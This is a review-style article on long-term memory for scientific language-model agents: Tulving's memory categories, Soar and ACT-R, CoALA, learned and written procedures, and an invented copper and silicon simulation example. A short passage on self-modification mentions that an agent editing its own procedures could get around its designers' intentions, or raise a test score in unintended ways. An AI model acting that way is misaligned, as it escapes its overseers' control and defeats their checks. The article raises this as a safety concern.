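# Semantic and episodic memory for language-model agents in science: does it help them adapt from one task to the next?

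## Three kinds of long-term memory, in minds and in agents

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. At each turn, the model reads an account of the task and of what has happened so far, chooses an action, and calls a tool to carry it out, such as a search engine, a simulation program or a laboratory instrument. The model then reads the tool's result as text, and the loop continues until the agent finishes the task or gives up. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including its actions and outcome. Scientists use such agents to set up simulations, analyse data and plan experiments.

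Most scientific agents keep no memory of a run after it ends. Nothing a language model reads or writes during a run changes its weights, the numbers set by training, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless" because they carry no information from one call to the next. Within a run, the agent's program compensates by sending the model the growing transcript at every turn, but it drops the transcript when the run ends. The next run starts from the same weights, tools and prompt (the instructions developers wrote in advance), so an agent that has found out why a calculation fails may well have to find out again.

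Text is easy to save to disk and paste into a later prompt, but it is less clear what to save, in what form, and whether it will help with a different task. Researchers studying these questions have taken most of their vocabulary from psychology, often through an older kind of AI that tried to imitate human memory.

### Facts, events and know-how

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed distinguishing semantic memory from episodic memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as what words mean, how concepts relate, and which rules and formulas apply. Episodic memory holds events that a person lived through, each with its time and place. Knowing that copper conducts electricity draws on semantic memory, while recalling the afternoon when a school experiment with copper wire blew a fuse draws on episodic memory.

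Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how Tulving's account changed over the following decades. In the 1972 version, semantic memory keeps no record of how it acquired its contents, supports inference and generalisation, and resists forgetting better than episodic memory does. At first Tulving offered the division as a "pre-theoretical position", a convenient way to sort phenomena. He did not claim until his 1983 book that the two systems work by partly different principles and that one can operate without the other. He still held that they interact almost all the time, since most remembered events have factual content that semantic memory has already shaped.

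The 1983 book also distinguished both kinds from procedural memory, the knowledge of how to do things. Tulving called semantic and episodic memory "propositional". Their contents can be brought to mind and stated, are true or false, and can be acquired from a single experience. Skill at riding a bicycle has none of these properties. Psychologists often group memory for facts and events as declarative memory and contrast it with procedural memory.

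In 1972 Tulving described episodic memory as a more or less faithful record of experience, but he later accepted that people partly rebuild an event each time they recall it. A log file of an agent's run is closer to his earlier description, since it keeps every command and error message exactly, though this makes it very long. If a model condenses the log into a summary, it reconstructs events somewhat as people do and can introduce errors.

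### Soar and ACT-R

Computer scientists built these categories into programs long before language models existed. A cognitive architecture is a program that defines an agent's memory systems and basic processing steps, which stay the same across tasks, while developers or experience supply the knowledge. Two of the best known came from Carnegie Mellon University. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the 1980s, mainly as a basis for capable artificial agents. John Anderson and his collaborators developed ACT-R mainly to model how people behave, including their reaction times and mistakes.

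Both architectures store procedural memory as production rules, which pair a condition with an action. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example: "IF you see a light, THEN press the button". The architecture compares its rules with the contents of working memory, a small store that describes the present situation and goal. It then selects an action, which changes working memory so that other rules match. Repeating this cycle produces long chains of behaviour. When several rules compete, the choice depends partly on a utility score that past rewards raise or lower.

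Facts are stored separately, in declarative memory, and affect behaviour only when a rule retrieves them. The rule places a cue, a partial description of the wanted item, in working memory, and the architecture returns the best match. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), a paper on teaching words to a Soar agent, points out that this arrangement has an advantage over rules, because any part of a stored fact can serve as the cue, while a rule runs only from its condition to its action. For example, an agent can use a stored fact linking copper to a lower setting to find either the setting for copper or the materials that need the lower setting, but a rule that lowers the setting for copper can't be used to find those materials.

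ACT-R and Soar store episodes differently. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes ACT-R as having a single declarative memory, whose items, or chunks, can encode both facts and events. Soar has separate semantic and episodic memories. An agent must deliberately save an item to semantic memory, while episodic memory automatically records snapshots of working memory as it changes. Given a cue, episodic memory returns the most recent snapshot that matches in full, or the closest one if none does, and the agent can then step forwards or backwards through the neighbouring snapshots. An ACT-R model can imitate this by writing times into its chunks, but this takes extra work and does not capture the whole situation at once. Laird nevertheless ranks the split between the stores as the least fundamental of the main differences between the two designs. Separate stores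 are therefore one engineering choice among several for giving an agent the ability it needs, which is to find an event together with its circumstances and what followed.

Knowledge can also move between stores. In both Soar and ACT-R, a fact that the agent once had to look up can become part of a procedure. When a Soar agent's rules fail to settle what to do next, the architecture declares an impasse and opens a subgoal in which the agent can reason at length and look things up. If the reasoning succeeds, Soar compiles it into a new rule, and the agent acts at once the next time the situation arises. ACT-R merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other, but the agent starts using the merged rule in place of the originals only after several repetitions.

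### Which memory comes back

A large store is of little use unless the right item comes out of it. ACT-R's answer is a number for each chunk, its activation, which estimates how likely the chunk is to be of use now. Anderson et al., in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), give the part that depends on past use, the base-level activation:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the model has used the item, *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the *j*th use, and *d* sets how fast the effect of each use fades. The usual value of *d* is 0.5, which makes each term one over the square root of the elapsed time.

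If a model used an item 1 day ago and 4 days ago, the two uses contribute 1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5, so B = ln 1.5 = 0.41. An item used once, 100 days ago, contributes 0.1 and scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Under this formula, forgetting is quick at first and then slow. For an item used once, every fourfold increase in age lowers B by the same 0.69, whether from 1 day to 4 or from 25 to 100.

The formula rests on a study in which Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how well the frequency and recency of an item's past appearances predicted whether it would appear again. The expression inside the logarithm tracked the odds that it would. The absolute scores depend on the unit of time (in hours, both of the scores above fall by 1.59), so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Here the difference is 2.71, which means the odds are 15 times as high for the recently used item.

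Two further equations turn activation into behaviour. The time needed to retrieve a chunk is proportional to e<sup>−A</sup>, where *A* is its total activation, so the old item would take 15 times as long. The chance of retrieving it at all is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/s}}$$

where τ is a threshold and *s*, typically about 0.4, is the amount of random noise. With a threshold of −1, chosen here for illustration, the recent item comes back 97% of the time and the old one about 4%.

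Total activation adds a term for the present context. Each element of the current goal raises the activation of the chunks it is linked to, but the more links it has, the less it raises each one. Anderson et al. illustrate this with an experiment in which people learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognising them for ten days. People were slower when the person or the place appeared in three sentences instead of one. Practice made everyone faster and narrowed the gap but did not close it. An agent that has worked on copper for a year will have a similar difficulty, because "copper" will be linked to nearly everything in its memory and will therefore be a poor cue.

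Agents built on language models mostly retrieve stored text by similarity of meaning instead. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent's program then fetches the items closest to the current question. Sumers and colleagues describe how Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters living in a small town, combined this measure of relevance with recency and importance. It calculated recency with a fixed rule and used the language model itself to rate importance.

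Recent work still uses ACT-R's formula. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) describes a memory system for language models that scores its items with base-level activation and a forgetting curve, with *d* anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The 100-day-old item above scores −1.38 when *d* is 0.3 and −3.22 when it is 0.7. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) uses 0.35 for items in working memory, which matches the roughly 18 seconds that people remember something without rehearsing it. No comparable measurement shows what value is right for a software agent whose tasks may arrive minutes or months apart.

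*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a score that is the sum of four terms: relevance to the question, activation, the reliability of the source and a penalty for stale or contradictory items. Its base term simplifies ACT-R's. It uses only a count of uses and one elapsed time, so it does not distinguish ten uses last year and one yesterday from eleven uses this week. However, it improves on ACT-R's term for agents by counting only successful uses. ACT-R's declarative formula counts every use, so bad advice would become easier to recall the more an agent consulted it.

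### The same stores in a language-model agent

Cognitive architectures became less popular in artificial intelligence because developers had to write many rules by hand, and the rules worked only in situations that logical statements could describe well. Sumers and colleagues thought language models could overcome both problems. A production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another. A language model also takes a string, and extends it using probabilities learned from a large body of text. If the two are alike in this way, the control structures once used with production rules may also suit language models. The framework Sumers and colleagues proposed, CoALA, divides an agent's memory much as Soar does.

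| Store | In Soar | In ACT-R | In a language-model agent, after Sumers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A graph describing the current situation and goals | A fixed set of small buffers | The variables from which the program assembles each prompt; in practice, largely the context window |
| Procedural memory | Rules that propose, evaluate and apply actions | Single production rules with utilities | The model's weights, and the agent's code, including its prompt templates and skills |
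| Semantic memory | A store of facts that the agent saves on purpose | Chunks in the one declarative memory | Reference texts, or conclusions that the agent has written down |
| Episodic memory | Automatic snapshots of working memory | Chunks in the same declarative memory | Records of earlier inputs, actions and outcomes |

The procedural row differs from the two below it because designers have to supply an agent's procedural memory. An agent can't exist without a model and some code, but its semantic and episodic stores may start empty or be missing. They were often missing in 2023, when Sumers and colleagues classified five well-known agents. Three had no entry for long-term memory, and Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, had only a library of skills in code. Generative Agents had both episodic and semantic memory. Sumers and colleagues also consider changes to procedural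 memory the most dangerous form of learning, since new code can introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions. A false note in a semantic store does damage only when the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Researchers disagree about whether procedural memory alone can be enough for scientific work.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but objects that it distinguishes semantic from episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating or decay. The paper argues that a factual claim should stay until better evidence replaces it, however old it is, while a record of what a user said yesterday should fade unless the agent turns it into something more lasting. The objection is fair for facts, since a solvent's boiling point does not depend on when someone last looked it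 up. The case for letting episodes fade is weaker in science than in conversation, because a failed simulation from last year is as informative as one from last week if the software and materials are the same.

### Writing, retrieving, updating and forgetting

An agent's program must do four things with whatever memory stores the agent has. The first is to write to them, saving either the raw record or a lesson drawn from it. Reflexion, another agent from 2023, saves lessons. After a failed attempt, the model reflects on what went wrong, and the program stores the conclusion for the next try. Sumers and colleagues quote one such note from a household task, "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", and count it as semantic memory because it is a fact about the world, stored without how the agent learned it.

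Retrieval then selects a few stored items and places them in the context window. The model cannot use items that are not retrieved. Retrieving too much is also a problem, because the window is limited and irrelevant notes draw the model's attention away from relevant ones.

Updating means correcting an item in place or marking that a newer one has replaced it, and forgetting means deleting an item or letting it become irretrievable. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues described both modification and deletion as understudied in language agents. The older architectures offer only partial guidance. Laird notes that neither ACT-R nor Soar has an explicit mechanism for forgetting declarative items; a chunk whose activation falls low enough is never retrieved. This works for items that have fallen out of use, but not for wrong items that are still retrieved often.

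Consolidation combines several of these operations. It turns records of particular runs into general facts, rules or procedures, and Soar long lacked a good account of it for semantic memory. A person can tell the agent the general knowledge that belongs in that store. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) proposes another source, a concept memory that gathers similar experiences, compares them and keeps what they have in common. In a language-model agent, the model can do the comparing by reading several run records and writing a rule that seems to cover them. It can do so during a task or offline, between tasks, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested. The rule is shorter than the records and easier to apply to a new case, but it may leave out a circumstance that mattered.

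### An invented example: a copper surface

This example and its numbers are invented. A chemist asks an agent for the energy of a copper surface. The agent's simulation tool uses density functional theory, a standard method for calculating how electrons are arranged in a material. The tool starts with a guess at the electron density, calculates the forces that density would exert on the electrons, and then calculates the new density those forces would produce. It repeats this until the old and new densities agree, which means the calculation has converged.

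Replacing the old density outright with the new one tends to overshoot, so the program mixes in only a fraction α of it:

$$n_{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\,n_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,n_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose that, close to the answer, the step from the old density to the new one points in the right direction but is *k* times as long as the remaining error. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − α*k*. Electrons move easily through a metal, so a small error in the density can cause a very large correction. Suppose *k* is 10 for this slab of copper. With the tool's default of α = 0.7, the multiplier is 1 − 7 = −6, so each round moves the density to the other side of the answer and six times as far from it. After 50 rounds the tool stops and returns the message "not converged".

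The agent's procedural memory has worked so far. The prompt lists the steps in order: build the slab, run the calculation, check that it converged, and report the energy. The tool has code to write the input file, start the program and detect the failure. Developers were right to build these in, since they apply to every surface anyone will ask about. But suppose the prompt's only instruction for a failed calculation is to try again, and trying again with the same settings fails in the same way.

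Semantic memory can hold an expert heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works. One example is to mix in less of the new density at each step if a surface calculation will not converge. With this rule in its context window, the agent knows which of the program's many settings to change, and in which direction. But the rule doesn't include a number. The agent might reasonably try a mixing fraction of 0.3, which would multiply the error by −2 each round, so its size would still double.

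An episodic record can save the agent that attempt. For example, in March the same agent may have worked on a copper slab of similar thickness, cut α from 0.7 to 0.3, seen the error grow, and run out of time. That run produced no energy, so a store that kept only successes would not include it. After reading the record, the agent skips 0.3 and tries 0.15. The multiplier is now −0.5, and the error falls to a millionth of its starting value in 20 rounds.

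Now the chemist asks for a silicon surface. Silicon is a semiconductor, so its electrons respond less freely, and *k* for this slab is 1.5. The default setting of α = 0.7 would have been nearly ideal, because it gives a multiplier of −0.05 and needs only 5 rounds. But the new request is worded much like the old one, so a search by text similarity retrieves the rule about surfaces. To be safe, the agent sets α to 0.15 from the start. Each round then removes only 22.5% of the error, so the calculation needs 55 rounds. The tool stops it at 50 and again reports "not converged".

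That message meets the rule's condition, so the agent retrieves the rule again and halves α to 0.075. The calculation would now need 116 rounds. A stateless baseline, the same agent with its memory wiped before every task, would have kept the default and finished much sooner.

The March record could have prevented this if the agent had checked the material as well as the error message, because an episode keeps the circumstances that the rule leaves out. The silicon failure is also worth storing, since a model given both records could rewrite the heuristic to say that the smaller fraction is for metals. But two records don't establish that rule, because they fit a rule about copper equally well, or one about thick slabs if the silicon slab was thin. The agent would need more runs, or advice from the chemist, to know which rule to store.

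## The argument that prompts and tools are not enough

In the copper and silicon example, the agent had a sound list of steps and a working tool, but it still needed facts and past cases to choose a mixing fraction. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) make a more general argument in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a language model works like human procedural memory, which is not enough on its own when the rules keep changing and feedback is unclear. They propose attaching separate components that learn. Both work for Aampe, a customer engagement company, and most of their examples come from that field, which involves deciding what messages to send to an app's users and when.

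### Language models as procedural memory

The argument starts from an analogy between training a language model and practising the piano. Practice strengthens connections in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, until the movements become automatic. On this view, training adjusts the model's weights until it completes familiar patterns of text automatically.

Wheeler and Jeunen trace several limits to this design, including a limited context window and no lasting state between calls. They add that a model has no means of consolidation, so a customer can complain repeatedly about late deliveries without the model forming a lasting record of the problem. Retrieval does not solve this, they argue, because documents enter the prompt as fixed text. Retrieval does not reconcile an early estimate of a delay in one record with a later estimate in another. Retraining the model on each user's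 history would be too expensive to do continuously. It also causes catastrophic forgetting, in which fitting the weights to new data damages performance on older tasks.

Another complaint is that training spreads facts across overlapping lists of numbers, so there is no single entry for "user X prefers eco-friendly products" that a program could find and correct. Wheeler and Jeunen also doubt that a model can link abstract preferences across sessions, for example by inferring that a user who wanted transparency about a late parcel might also want detailed ingredient lists in a food app.

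### Kind and wicked environments

How much these limits matter depends on the environment the agent works in, a

point Wheeler and Jeunen make using a distinction from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. In their version, a kind learning environment has stable rules, recurring patterns and clear feedback, as in chess or cooking from a recipe. A wicked one has shifting rules, sparse or ambiguous feedback and frequent novelty. For example, if a shopper leaves abruptly after seeing some recommendations, the agent cannot tell whether the cause was annoyance, distraction or indecision. Wheeler and Jeunen think language models can work alone in kind environments but need additional memory in wicked ones.

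Hogarth's own idea is a little different. He introduced it in 2001 with the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and they were always right because his hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, restate the idea as a comparison between a learning setting, where a person gathers information, and a target setting, where the person uses it. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

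Their main example is a personnel manager who has seen how earlier recruits performed and uses a test to select job applicants. The table lists the mismatches they describe, with invented equivalents for an agent that remembers its runs.

| Mismatch | The personnel manager | An agent with a memory of past runs |
|---|---|---|
| The learning setting leaves out relevant cases | Has no performance data on low scorers, because the firm hired none | Stores only successes, so it has no warning about settings that fail |
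| The target setting covers only part of what the person learned about | Does not realise that the strongest candidates no longer apply | Relies on an average success rate from a period when users also sent easy problems |
| The settings overlap, but something distorts the evidence | Sees high scorers do well partly because they receive special mentoring | Credits a heuristic with successes that came from a chemist correcting the input files |
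| The settings have nothing in common | Judges performance by physical appearance | Applies a lesson about one program's error code to another program, where the code means something else |

Changing rules are not central to this definition. Hogarth and colleagues mostly set changing environments aside, and note that they can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as with the seasons. The physician's trouble was that he drew the wrong lesson from plenty of experience, not that he remembered it poorly. Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample may not help when a mismatch is systematic.

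This is a problem for proposals to use memory as the solution to wicked environments, since a memory store mainly gives an agent a larger sample. The store also needs to record failures and the circumstances of each run, so that the agent can judge whether an old lesson fits a new task. Even then, one bad experience can stop an agent from gathering more evidence, which psychologists call the "hot stove" effect. An agent that notes "this solver crashes" after a crash caused by a full disk may never try the solver again.

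### A learner and an actor

Wheeler and Jeunen propose splitting an agent into a learner and an actor. The learner uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to the rewards that follow them. From the stream of actions and outcomes, it learns which choices succeed with which users. It passes a summary to the actor, a language model, as a prefix to the prompt, and the actor writes the message.

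One method they suggest for choosing what to try is Thompson sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's unknown success rate, θ. It draws a random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. If the learner starts with no preference and an option has since succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, a standard choice of distribution is

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}$$

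Suppose a user has opened 8 of 20 messages sent in the morning and 1 of 2 sent in the evening. The evening rate is higher but much less certain, and the learner has a 63% chance of choosing the evening for the next message. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the learner experiments less. A variant with a sliding window discards old results, so it starts exploring again if the user's habits change.

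This suits a laboratory less well than a company that sends thousands of messages and can waste some, because a simulation may take days and an experiment may use up a scarce sample. If an agent needed 20 trials to choose a mixing fraction, it would be better to ask a chemist.

The design also doesn't fully match the paper's diagnosis. Wheeler and Jeunen say language models lack episodic memory, but they propose semantic, associative and procedural modules. The associative module links states and actions that occur together, and no module is meant to store individual runs. The learner is also partly procedural by the standards of Soar and ACT-R, because it uses rewards to adjust preferences among actions.

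### The argument applied to science

The argument can be made for scientific agents without the analogy with the brain. Developers fix an agent's know-how in advance, but new tasks differ from the ones they had in mind. Whatever the agent learns while handling those differences is lost when the run ends. If so, the agent will keep meeting the same difficulties, and a memory that lasts between runs could spare it some of them.

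The claim about fixed know-how has support. Sumers and colleagues describe agent code as easy to interpret but often brittle, and limited to situations that its designer anticipates. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) presents a quantum chemistry system whose developers removed hard-coded policies from an earlier version so that it could reason about more varied tasks. They also increased the number of specialised agents from 23 to 58 and the number of tools from 18 to 34. The system has semantic and episodic memory, but it also searches for relevant material during a run. Searching is an alternative to remembering, at least for knowledge that someone has already written down.

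Researchers also complain that agents lose work. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *ScienceClaw* that in scientific agents "repairs rarely persist". In agents for scientific computing, software decides what the model sees at each step, and *Phronix* (2026) describes anything this software leaves out as "work the agent must reconstruct from scratch".

How much this matters depends on the task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that research agents with memory reached better solutions sooner, but that agents reset before each task often caught up near the deadline. Extracting useful lessons can also be difficult. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) describes its own attempts to learn from past scientific runs as exploratory, because the signals are noisy and it is hard to tell which tool was responsible for a result.

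It is less clear that science is a wicked environment. Zhang and colleagues point out that scientific software produces numerical diagnostics and constraint checks, which let an agent verify its intermediate steps. A message such as "not converged" is far easier to interpret than a shopper's lack of response. But a calculation can converge to the wrong magnetic state without any warning, and a laboratory may not discover a mistaken prediction for months.

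### Problems with the premises

Wheeler and Jeunen report no experiment, so they do not compare an agent that has their learner with the same agent without it. Their argument therefore depends on their claims about language models, some of which are too strong.

Those who argue that prompts and tools are not enough treat a model's weights as procedural memory. But *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, notes that pretrained weights also encode much semantic knowledge, or facts, even though an agent may keep an explicit store of facts as well. For example, a model can state that copper conducts electricity without consulting a database. The objection still holds in part, because people can't easily inspect, date or correct facts in the weights, and the weights contain nothing about a simulation that failed last March.

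Wheeler and Jeunen also say that language models often fail at tasks that demand strict logical consistency, and they blame the architecture for related failures. This claim is out of date, since language models now prove theorems, some in a form that software can check line by line. But reasoning well does not let a model keep what it learned in an earlier run, so a model that proves a theorem today will start tomorrow with no record of the approaches that failed. Better reasoning may still make memory less valuable, because a strong model can sometimes work out during a run what a weaker one would have had to remember.

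Their criticism of retrieval applies mainly to systems that only read from memory. Sumers and colleagues had already distinguished such systems from agents that also write to their own memory. An agent that can edit its notes can replace an early delivery estimate with a later one without a separate reinforcement learner.

### The case for explicit procedures

Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*. They think the neglected store is procedural memory in an explicit form that people can inspect and change. A model may have all the facts it needs for a long task and still attempt the steps in the wrong order, because retrieved facts do not specify the order. Nor does a record of one success by itself give an agent a procedure for a new task with a similar structure.

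They recommend Goal-Oriented Graphs, in which each node is a goal and the links show which goals must come first. In Minecraft, making a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots and sticks, and so on down to basic actions. Given a goal, the program retrieves the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the prompt as text. In the strictest version, the program also rejects any action that violates the order.

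The evidence comes from 66 Minecraft tasks at seven levels of difficulty, each run 30 times. A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. With Llama 3.2-Vision, agents using the graph succeeded in 72.3% of runs at the gold level and 66.1% at the diamond level, where every comparison method scored zero. With Gemma 3, they succeeded in 72.2% and 31.7%. No comparison method exceeded 7.5% on gold or 11.5% on diamond with either model.

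These are large differences, but Minecraft is a favourable setting, with exact recipes already written down. Both models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that models trained for extended reasoning partly close the gap, that the evidence covers only one domain, and that their graphs do not yet learn from experience. Such a graph could include an instruction for the chemist's agent to check convergence before reporting an energy, but the failed run in March would not improve the graph.

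It is also debatable whether the experiment favours procedural over semantic memory, because a statement such as "A diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks" can be true or false, and Tulving would have called it propositional. One of the comparison methods, GraphRAG, built a graph of entities and their relations from the same source material. Its graph had 12,388 nodes, against 703 for the goal graph. On the intermediate "stone" tasks with Llama 3.2-Vision, GraphRAG succeeded in 37.8% of runs, against 80.0% for the goal graph. The comparison is good evidence for organising written knowledge around goals, whether that knowledge is called procedural or semantic.

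### Fixed or learned

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "procedural". Wheeler and Jeunen use it for patterns that training has fixed in the weights, while Leung and colleagues want the steps described in a form that people can read and edit. Neither usage settles whether an agent can learn procedures from its own work.

*Memp* (2025) makes a complaint much like Wheeler and Jeunen's, that agents' procedural knowledge is handcrafted, held in brittle prompt templates or buried in model weights. It distils procedures from past runs and keeps updating them, and reports that this raised success rates and reduced the number of steps on similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues also turn successful repairs into procedures. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a wider move towards writing procedural memory as skills that agents can share, so this kind of memory is less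 neglected than Leung and colleagues suggest.

Some systems learn both kinds of content. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) keeps two memories. The agents that direct a project use a memory of research findings. The agent that carries out the work uses a memory of what the code already does, made up of a short file for orientation and longer documentation that it can search.

| Content | Fixed in advance | Learned from the agent's runs |
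|---|---|---|
| How to do things | Prompts and tools; the goal graphs of Leung and colleagues | The procedures in *Memp* and those of Zhang and colleagues; the code notes in *DiscoveryAgent* |
| Facts and general rules | Manuals and reference databases | The findings in *DiscoveryAgent* |
| Particular runs | Worked examples that developers chose | Records of the agent's own successes and failures |

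Wheeler and Jeunen's proposal would change both what an agent's memory contains and where it comes from. If an agent improved after gaining a store of learned facts, the improvement might come from the facts in particular or from learning of any kind. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving two agents the same past runs, having one turn them into facts and the other into procedures, and comparing both with a stateless baseline. Until someone runs that comparison, the argument supports learned memory in general more than semantic and episodic memory in particular.

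### Letting an agent change its own procedures

Safety is a separate reason to prefer facts and episodes. Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory the riskiest store to change. They are especially wary of an agent changing how it learns or makes decisions, because this could affect both how well it works and whether it still does what its designers want. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that made such changes. They recommend that an imagined shopping assistant be allowed to add records of customer interactions, but only to read the product list and its own code.

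Zhang and colleagues let their system change its procedures but test each change first. The editable part of the system contains skills and "Operators", executable components with defined inputs and outputs. When a workflow fails and the agent then repairs it, the system extracts the repair as a candidate update. It reruns the original task from a clean state to check that the repair works again. It then tries the updated program on independent tasks, and keeps the update only if the score rises:

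$$A_{r+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_r & \text{if } Q(\tilde{A}_r) > Q(A_r) \\ A_r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *A<sub>r</sub>* is the current program, *Ã<sub>r</sub>* is the best candidate that stays within budget and passes integrity checks, and *Q* is the success rate on the independent tasks, averaged across 23 disciplines.

A rule to use a smaller mixing fraction for every surface would become permanent only if it helped with surfaces other than copper, and a silicon slab among the test tasks would count against it. The procedure should therefore catch many ordinary bugs and overgeneralisations. It is less likely to catch a change that raises the score in a way the designers didn't intend, unless one of the integrity checks covers it.

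Facts and procedures are also hard to separate in a language-model agent, because both can reach the model as text. A note that "copper calculations don't need a convergence check" looks like a fact, but it could change the agent's behaviour as much as an edited prompt would. Sumers and colleagues' warning is most convincing for code, which can run without the model processing it again.

### Different rules for updating

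If facts and episodes are kept in separate stores, the stores should presumably behave differently. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* criticises CoALA for not giving them different update rules. It finds a related mistake in NornicDB, a database for AI agents, which gives episodic memories a half-life of 7 days, semantic memories 69 days and procedural memories 693 days. A fact in semantic memory therefore keeps less than 3% of its original weight after a year, even if it is still true.

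The paper proposes three lasting layers, plus a fourth for the reasoning a model does in the moment. Facts in the knowledge layer last until they are superseded, and a superseded claim stays on record with its source. Experiences in the memory layer fade. The "wisdom" layer contains advice, and changes only when there is enough evidence. Advice from a single episode counts as a prediction and can change freely. It becomes a core pattern once three independent sessions support it, and resists change after ten rounds of consolidation without a contradiction.

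The criticism of CoALA is slightly overstated, because the shopping assistant can write to its episodic memory, though not to its semantic memory. But this design choice concerns only one application, and CoALA has no general rule for handling new evidence that contradicts a stored fact.

A small pilot gives the proposal limited support. On questions about long conversations, with 80 questions per condition, separate stores for facts and experiences scored 46.3%, against 33.4% for a single store. But the program received the correct category of each question in advance. In a smaller test on two conversations, where a simple keyword method chose the store instead, separate stores scored 12.5 percentage points lower than the single store.

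Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, list outdated knowledge as a problem for scientific agents, which supersession would help with. They also note that an insight may depend on a minor experimental result from months or years earlier. A store that lets episodes fade could lose that result.

Counting confirmations is not enough for heuristics either. Suppose the rule about smaller mixing fractions works in three sessions, on slabs of copper, silver and gold. It would then qualify as a core pattern but still fail on silicon. The agent would need a record of which materials it had tried to see this risk.

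## Expert knowledge written in by people

A chemist who knows that the smaller mixing fraction is only for metals could write this down before the agent runs its first calculation. The agent would then start with the rule and its limits instead of having to fail on silicon to learn them. The specialist would need time to write the rule and later to keep it correct.

Developers often supply such rules as skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions and often reference documents and scripts. The agent's program keeps each skill's name and short description in the context window, and the agent opens the full file when a task seems to need it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills. Its descriptions take up about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 480,000 for the full instruction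 files. One skill contains the rule that three mice with 100 cells measured in each are a sample of three, not 300. An agent that breaks this rule can write code that runs without errors and still greatly overstate the certainty of its conclusion.

Kassis and colleagues call the contents of their skills procedural knowledge, although the rule about mice, like a Minecraft recipe, is closer to semantic memory. Many skills mix rules like this with lists of steps, so comparing agents with and without skills usually tests both kinds of memory together. Kassis and colleagues have not tested whether their library as a whole improves an agent's work.

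### MarkovSim: a written procedure for long simulations

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows what an agent can do with written procedures and no memory of earlier runs. The agent writes scripts for Abaqus, a commercial simulation program, to carry out finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves equations for quantities such as stress and temperature in each.

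Three agents work in sequence. The first uses a checklist to turn the request into a complete problem specification, and asks the engineer for anything missing. The second divides the work into steps, each with an objective, an approach and a way to check the result, and the engineer approves this plan. The third builds the model one step at a time, and is always in one of five states:

- In *generation*, the agent writes a script for the current step.
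- In *verification*, it tries the script on a temporary copy of the model. It checks whether the script ran, and then whether the physics is right, by reading back properties such as the number of elements and by looking at rendered images. If both checks pass, the step becomes part of the committed model.
- In *refinement*, it works out why a check failed, records the diagnosis and revises the script.
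- In *ask human*, it consults the engineer, because a decision needs judgement or because repeated attempts have failed.
- *Exception* is a pause from which the system can recover if the agent itself fails.

Each time the agent starts generation, verification or refinement, the program discards the transcript and builds a new prompt. It contains the current state, the plan for the current step, an inventory of the Abaqus model so far and the paths to the relevant folders. Everything else stays on disk in a fixed layout that the agent can search. One set of folders holds the plan. Another, the memory tree, holds every attempt at every step, with its script, the check results and a note on what went wrong. Abaqus's own file holds the committed model, and the program updates the inventory from it after each step.

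These records are episodic in form, but the agent uses them only in the run that produced them. Lei and colleagues ran every test in an independent session, so no diagnosis carried over to the next problem.

They also separate procedural knowledge, by which they mean how to operate the system itself, from domain knowledge of physics and Abaqus. The table shows where the agent that builds the model finds each kind.

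| Place | When the agent reads it | Procedural knowledge | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Always | Its role, an overview of the states, an index of skills | Coordinate conventions, the Abaqus set-up |
| Skills | On entering a state, or on demand | What to do in each state, how to lay out the memory tree | How to run scripts and query the model |
| Notes and templates | On demand | None | How to check geometry, loads, meshes and so on |
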